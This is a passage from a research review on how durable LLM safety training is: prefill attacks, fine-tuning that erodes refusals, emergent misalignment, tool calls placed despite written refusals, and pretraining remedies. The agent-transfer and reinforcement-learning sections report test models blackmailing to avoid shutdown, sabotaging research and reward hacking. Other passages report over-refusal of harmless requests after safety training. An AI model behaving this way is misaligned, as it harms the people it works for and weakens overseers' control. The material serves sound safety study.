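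Results from DPO fit neither account neatly. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, started with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters that no longer had their built-in refusals. They measured how far DPO lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 harmful answers:

suppression at token t = ln π_before(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁) − ln π_after(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

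Standard DPO had a large effect well past the opening. Between positions 20 and 100, it produced an average suppression of 3.3, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. One likely reason is that the rejected answers in the training data were harmful throughout, so DPO pushed down every part of them. Training also ran for five passes, and the gradient on a confident token grows once its probability starts to fall.

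Yet these models still continued a harmful answer about 45% of the time once it had begun. Suppression shows only that the words of one answer became less likely. The probability may have moved to other harmful wording, much as likelihood displacement moves it to answers outside the training pairs. A depth test therefore needs to sample continuations as well as measure token probabilities.

### Teaching the model to recover

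To fix this, Qi and colleagues trained the model on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. Half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals, and the rest began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To protect the model's other abilities, they also included ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B Chat went on to give a harmful answer.

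| Harmful tokens already in place | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence at later positions rose sharply, while the model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

A model that recovers from a harmful start to its answer may still fail to recover from harmful text later on, so distance from the first token does not fully measure how deep the change goes. Lyu and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings of 50 tokens, then tested it on harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens. It gave harmful answers 4% to 21% of the time when the passage came at the start, but 18% to 34% when it came after part of a refusal. They then varied where the harmful passages appeared in the training answers, choosing the point where the model was most likely to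 continue them. This cut the rate for later passages to 3–6% and left the rate for opening passages almost unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues kept the DPO loss but sorted the pairs from easy to hard, trained in three stages, and made the current policy the new reference model after each stage. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models continued harmful answers about 23% of the time instead of 45%. Scores on general knowledge and everyday reasoning changed by about 3 points at most, and the models still refused almost no harmless requests. Total suppression over the whole answer also roughly tripled, so the method mostly strengthened suppression throughout the answer. Replacing the reference model probably contributed, because it lets the policy move further from its starting point.

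Bach and colleagues used a penalty to push the tuned model further from its base model on harmful answers. It applies to tokens that the base model favours more than the tuned model does, which they interpret as signs of unfinished training. That interpretation is doubtful. Probabilities add up to one, so any training that makes some tokens more likely must leave others that the base model favours more, and most of those they found were punctuation and formatting. The method still worked to varying degrees:

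| Model | Harmful continuations | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0% → 0.5% | 45.0 → 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.1% → 14.8% | 68.0 → 68.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 85.9% → 44.3% | 71.8 → 71.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% → 16.4% | 73.0 → 72.7 |

On Llama 2, recovery examples did almost as well, with 0.8%.

### Protecting the first few tokens

Another approach accepts that the opening matters most and protects it when someone trains the model further, since later training can remove refusals. Qi and colleagues changed the SFT loss so that each token's gradient has a weight of

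w = 2σ( β_t × [ ln π_start(y_t) − ln π(y_t) ] )

Here π_start is the model before the new training, both probabilities depend on the prompt and earlier tokens, and β_t sets how strongly the loss limits change at position t. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under π_start. They set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token's log-probability has risen by 1, its weight is 0.24 if β_t is 2 but 0.95 if β_t is 0.1. The opening therefore soon stops changing, while training can keep changing the rest of the answer.

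Ordinary SFT on conversation summaries raised Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the first five tokens protected, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost as well (50.1 against 51.7). The gap was larger on school maths, where accuracy was 37.4% with protection and 41.7% without, although protection did not lower Gemma's accuracy on the same task. Protecting five tokens preserved most refusals, which is further evidence that the original safety training was shallow. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) chooses which tokens to protect by comparing the tuned and base models' probabilities, rather than by fixed position.

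### Assessing the request before answering

Some 2026 designs have the model judge the request before it answers. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a harmful purpose emerges over several turns. Their model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. In one version, a simple rule rewards the model for refusing in conversations known to be harmful and complying in those known to be harmless, so training needs no AI judge. The table compares this version with DPO on the same data.

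| Model | Safe answers | Harmless requests refused | Conversation quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 59.9% | 10.0% | 6.20 |
| with DPO | 69.4% | 10.4% | 6.26 |
| with assessment first | 90.4% | 20.4% | 5.86 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 46.1% | 7.2% | 6.08 |
| with DPO | 80.2% | 26.0% | 5.87 |
| with assessment first | 93.4% | 26.4% | 7.36 |

Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest, but on a second set of harmless requests, the rate of wrong refusals rose from 30% to 54% for Llama and from 16% to 57% for Qwen.

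To isolate the effect of training, Ma and colleagues compared the trained model with an untrained one given the same instructions. They measured how far the two diverged on ordinary replies from the original model, which contain no assessment or decision. The divergence was spread over the positions where the trained model usually writes its assessment, peaked near where it usually writes its decision, and then faded. A peak well after the first token is hard to explain by position alone, but this one matches only the decision's usual position, since the replies contain no actual decision.

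In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the models' decision with a decision to refuse, and even the untrained models then always gave a safe reply. Protection was still limited when a reply began harmfully despite a decision to refuse. The trained Llama model's safety declined gradually, while the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than its untrained version. The design therefore still depends on a few important tokens, but it puts them where a developer can read and reward them.

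*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that write out their reasoning. The method first fine-tunes the model to assess a harmful request, identify and justify the concern, refuse, and suggest something safe. Reinforcement learning then rewards a sound assessment, harmless content, agreement between reasoning and answer, and useful advice. If the safety update conflicts with the update for general reasoning, the method replaces it with the closest update that doesn't conflict. For example, a safety update of (3, −1) and a reasoning update of (0, 1) conflict in the second number, so the safety update becomes (3, 0). In tests on models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, the method improved safety and reduced wrong refusals without harming general reasoning.

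Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, also favour training on reasoning, but they use "shallow" in a different sense. They argue that models often refuse harmful requests without reasoning about why the requests are harmful, and so fail to recognise the same intent when it is worded less directly. A model could have this weakness even if its refusals were robust at every token of the answer.

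### Small models and one kind of behaviour

Most of these measurements come from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and results from different papers are hard to compare. For example, Llama 2 7B Chat continued harmful answers 23% of the time in Bach and colleagues' test and 42–57% of the time in Qi and colleagues'. Comparisons of chat and base models also reflect the effects of SFT, so Kumar and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of DPO better. In that experiment, the change extended well past the opening of the answer.

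Token probabilities also do not show everything the model has learned. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through harmful answers, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at that marker indicated that the answer was harmful, and this signal became clearer as the answer went on. The signal was much weaker at the answer's own tokens. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, treats claims that safety training changes behaviour without fully changing internal representations as hypotheses about particular models, not settled explanations.

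Refusals may also be unusually shallow, because their first words nearly settle the outcome. A maths solution can go wrong on any line, so Young's result would predict a useful training signal until much later in the answer. *Shallow Preference Signals* found that general preference data often has an early signal too, but that does not prove that the trained behaviour is equally shallow. A developer can test other behaviours directly by supplying a bad start to an answer and sampling what follows. To test for sycophancy, the developer could start the answer by agreeing with a user's false belief and measure how often the model goes on to correct it.

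## Testing whether the change survives further training and new situations

A preference-trained model that passes its tests at release can still fail later if someone trains it again for another purpose or uses it in a setting that the comparisons did not cover. Companies routinely do both when they fine-tune chat models on their own data and connect them to software that can take actions.

### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

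Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on public datasets of ordinary requests, with one pass over each. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst score.

| Later training data | Model | Before | After |
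|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% | 18.8% |

In both models, refusals weakened more for requests involving fraud and economic harm than for most other kinds of request, so an average across categories can understate the largest declines.

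Further fine-tuning may undo a model's safety training while hardly changing its useful abilities. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had learned to refuse through SFT or DPO. After only 100 harmless examples, the rate of unsafe answers rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by about 10%. Randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as those picked for a strong or weak conflict with the safety training, which doesn't fit the common explanation that a few unusual, conflicting examples cause the damage.

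Guo and colleagues then converted the internal state at each layer into token scores and compared words that open a refusal with words that open a compliant answer. After the harmless training, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliant words rose more. Supplying a fixed refusal-style opening cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50% without any training. The model therefore still represented the request as one to refuse, but its last layers no longer turned that into a refusal.

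### The case for elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation, which they call elasticity. They argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining because the pretraining data are so much larger than the fine-tuning data.

Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. A text to which the model gives probability p can be stored in −log₂ p bits, so a text with a probability of one in eight takes 3 bits. Training that raises the probability of a dataset therefore also compresses it better. Suppose one model has to compress a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and a still smaller third dataset. As the third dataset grows, the model compresses the first two less well. Ji and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

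rate of loss on alignment data = k × rate of loss on pretraining data

where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weaker spring further. For Llama 2, with its human comparisons as the alignment data, k would be about 1,300.

The proof assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence, usually without the pretraining data in later stages. The theorem therefore does not directly describe forgetting. The proof also assumes that the frequencies of texts in each dataset follow a particular power law, an assumption Ji and colleagues call the theory's main weakness.

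Their experiments tested two predictions. The first was that moving a model back towards its pretrained state is easier than moving it forward. They saved three versions of a model during SFT, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the smallest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is weak evidence, because the two directions used different answers. If the earlier versions wrote more predictable text, the loss on it would be lower anyway.

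The second prediction was that a more thoroughly trained model would rebound faster. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples started with better scores, but their scores dropped faster before levelling off, and ended up worse. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models (Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

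These results fit the theory, but they also fit simpler explanations. Larger models may learn any new data faster, including data that teach the opposite behaviour. All the training was supervised, so the experiments did not test RLHF or DPO. The later examples also taught the opposite of the earlier ones. To show that a model tends to return to its pretrained state, researchers would need to train it on unrelated data and find that many different behaviours moved towards the base model's. "Elasticity" is a reasonable name for how easily small datasets reverse fine-tuning, but it is not yet an established mechanism.

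### Narrow training with broad effects

Later training can also change a model's behavior in areas that the training did not cover. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

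Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learned something about the intentions behind the answers. One hypothesis is that many harmful behaviours share internal features, so strengthening a feature through one behaviour also strengthens the others. In support, they cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature, which became stronger during such training and was then active on unrelated questions.

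Models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, and models trained to stop refusing did not become broadly malicious. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from a loss of refusals, and a developer who tests only refusals would miss it. A base model trained on insecure code also gave far more harmful answers than one trained on secure code, so the effect isn't simply a return to pretrained behavior.

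The effect was stronger in more capable models. It was nearly absent in weaker recent models and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, and alignment scores fell in all four. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the harm is broad but uneven. A model's internal states on a question before the narrow training helped to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. GPT-4o also gave more harmful answers when Betley and colleagues asked for them in a format that resembled code.

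### From refusing in chat to acting with tools

An agent can do harm through tool calls, which are commands to other software such as a database or an email system. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that a model can refuse a request in its written reply and still carry out the forbidden tool call. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared the same kind of model as a chatbot and as an agent, and also found prohibited calls alongside written refusals. According to the paper, this happens because SFT and RLHF mainly shape the text, while the choice of tool calls receives little direct training.

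A raw count of forbidden calls mixes two problems, because some models would have agreed to the request in chat as well. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) separates them with 2,304 prompts, arranged in matched groups of three, and 20 forbidden actions that software can detect automatically. It counts only the requests that a model refused in chat:

transfer failure = forbidden calls on requests refused in chat / all requests refused in chat

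*Behavior Beyond Text* found that refusals in text did not reliably carry over to tool calls. Suppose one model refuses 90 of 100 requests in chat but makes forbidden tool calls on 9 of those 90, while another refuses 30 and makes forbidden calls on 3 of those 30. Both have a transfer failure rate of 10%, although the second model is much less safe overall.

Anthropic has published the most detailed account from an AI laboratory. In tests using fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes. Preference training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have generalised badly, or the safety data might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on behaviour learned in pretraining.

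Anthropic mostly attributes Claude 4's bad behaviour in tests, such as blackmail, to a gap in its training. Nearly all of the preference data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness came from ordinary chats without tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing a story about some other AI. Training the base model on stories about well-behaved AIs, without changing the later stages, made it behave better, even though the stories did not target blackmail or the other tested behaviours.

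Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways to fill the gap. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional SFT data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that discuss the ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
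| More of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that behaviour taught in chat can transfer to agents. The training chats contained no tools, and the user faced the dilemma, not the AI. The result depended heavily on the quality of the chats. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

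Good results on a known test are limited evidence that a model will behave well in new situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in very different situations, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. In a follow-up, Anthropic explored a wide range of simulated deployments and found new kinds of concerning behaviour, despite the progress on blackmail.

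### Habits learned in reinforcement learning

An agent may also misbehave because a different stage of training taught it to. thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, and it then learned to cheat on real coding tasks used for reinforcement learning. Learning to cheat also led it to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. RLHF with ordinary chat prompts then made the model behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks.

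chrisg777's notes, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, report that the order of the two stages made no difference. Adding agentic prompts to the RLHF stage removed the misbehaviour, but those prompts resembled the test.

In both Anthropic cases, preference training covered chat but not agents. With Claude 4, the bad behaviour apparently came from pretraining, and reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness reduced it. In the cheating experiment, reinforcement learning created the bad behaviour, and preference training kept it from showing in chat. Better preference data can fix the first problem, but fixing the second also requires changing the tasks that reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent the second problem.

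### Other languages and long conversations

Some behaviour carries over between languages. OpenAI noticed that InstructGPT, whose data was nearly all in English, could follow instructions in other languages, though it sometimes answered them in English. Abilities can also decline in languages that the training leaves out, as they did in the larger Tülu 2 models after DPO on mostly English data. Neither result shows whether a model's refusals or honesty carry over, so those need separate tests in each language.

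Even direct training does not reliably make a model safe in long conversations where a harmful purpose emerges gradually. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct still gave unsafe answers nearly a third of the time after DPO on such conversations.

### Protecting the behaviour during later training

The simplest remedy is to mix safety examples into the new data. Qi and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca:

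| Safety examples added | Worst-scoring answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

The first 250 examples helped most, and adding more made little difference. None of the mixtures restored the original 5.5%. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that a few safety examples could restore refusals after harmless training had weakened them. The two studies used different models, but repairing a model after fine-tuning may work better than protecting it during fine-tuning.

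In work cited by Betley and colleagues, emergent misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the training examples, and a small amount of later training on harmless examples greatly reduced it. But training on harmless data also weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments, so later training that reduces emergent misalignment could damage other behaviour.

Limiting how far the weights move also helps. Guo and colleagues found that training only a small adapter, or using an optimiser that avoids sharply curved parts of the loss, reduced the early damage but gave less protection as the dataset grew. Another option is reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, which tends to disturb other behaviour less than SFT.

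The main remedy for poor transfer is to train on a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues took chat prompts from harmlessness training and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, yet behaviour in the agent tests improved faster. The gain was small, but the change takes little work for a developer who already has chat data.

### Placing the behaviour in pretraining

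If a model falls back on pretraining in situations its later training didn't cover, changing the pretraining data should improve its behavior there. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. About 1% of one model's data was synthetic documents in which AIs faced a high-stakes choice and acted well. They then asked the models which of two actions an AI assistant would take.

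| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, topics in the documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the fairer test, because the researchers had written the documents to match the first column's questions. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The difference survived SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, and the model trained on ordinary text did so 34% of the time.

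Developers don't have to repeat pretraining to get most of this benefit. Models trained on about 500 million tokens of the documents at the very end of pretraining made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after SFT and DPO, compared with 13.2% for models that saw the documents throughout. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points. The method did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what an agent would do. Tice and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

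Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and fictional stories about good AIs, which cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, instead train the model to check text as it writes. They split each pretraining document into segments of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each segment "Safe" or "Unsafe", and they insert the label into the text. After an unsafe segment they add the end marker, so the model learns to stop there. They use the same format for the SFT data.

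To compare this with filtering, the researchers built an artificial world of invented drugs and effects. A model could learn what a drug does, but was supposed to refuse if asked which drug would cause a given harm. All the models refused direct requests after SFT, so the researchers tested them with the start of a compliant answer already written, and again after fine-tuning on harmless data.

| Pretraining data | Harmful answers after a supplied opening | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
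|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | – |
| Harmful answers rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | – |
| All mentions of harmful effects removed | near 0% | near 0% | 53.9% |
| Harmful answers removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

Removing the harmful answers was not enough, because a model that has read that a drug causes heart failure can work out the answer when asked which drug causes it. Removing every mention of harmful effects worked, but it also destroyed useful knowledge. Li and colleagues then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of real web text, and the model with safety verdicts in its pretraining data again resisted both kinds of test better than an ordinary one. That model also had verdicts in its SFT data, so the improvement can't be attributed to pretraining alone. Both pretraining studies used small models,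 so for larger ones these methods are only promising additions to preference training.

### A test plan

Developers need a fixed set of tests to run on every version of the model. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend recording the exact version tested and setting the number of attempts per prompt in advance. The number of attempts matters because a model that gives a harmful answer in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts.

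| What to measure | When | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused, by category | After every training stage and every later fine-tune, however harmless | Either rate rises by 5 points |
| The same rates in a copy fine-tuned on harmless data like customers' | Before release | Either rate rises by 5 points |
| Open questions unrelated to the new training data | After every narrow fine-tune | More harmful answers than from a control model trained on clean data of the same kind |
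| Matched requests in chat and with simulated tools | Before the model gets access to real tools | Any irreversible forbidden action on a request that it refused in chat |
| The same requests in other languages and late in long conversations | Before release for those uses | A harmful-answer rate 5 points above that for single requests in English |
| Agent scenarios unlike any in the training data | Before each release | Misbehaviour falls in familiar scenarios but not in these |

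The 5-point limit suits a test of about 330 requests. At a rate of 5%, chance moves the result by about 1.2 points, so a rise to 10% is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 30 requests in a category, chance moves a 10% rate by about 5.5 points, so each important category needs a few hundred requests. General benchmarks cannot replace these tests. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety after harmless fine-tuning, found that output quality often held steady or improved while harmful behaviour returned.

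When a test fails, the developer should run it on the saved checkpoints from each stage:

1. If the base model and every later version fail, preference training probably never covered the situation. Add varied examples of it, with answers that explain the reasons for the choice.
2. If the model passed after preference training and failed after reinforcement learning, look for tasks that reward cheating and fix them before adding more preference data.
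3. If it failed only after a later fine-tune, go back to the previous version or train briefly on safety examples, then repeat the whole set of tests.

Once a developer has used scenarios to repair a model, those scenarios can no longer test how it handles unfamiliar situations, so the developer has to replace them before the next release.
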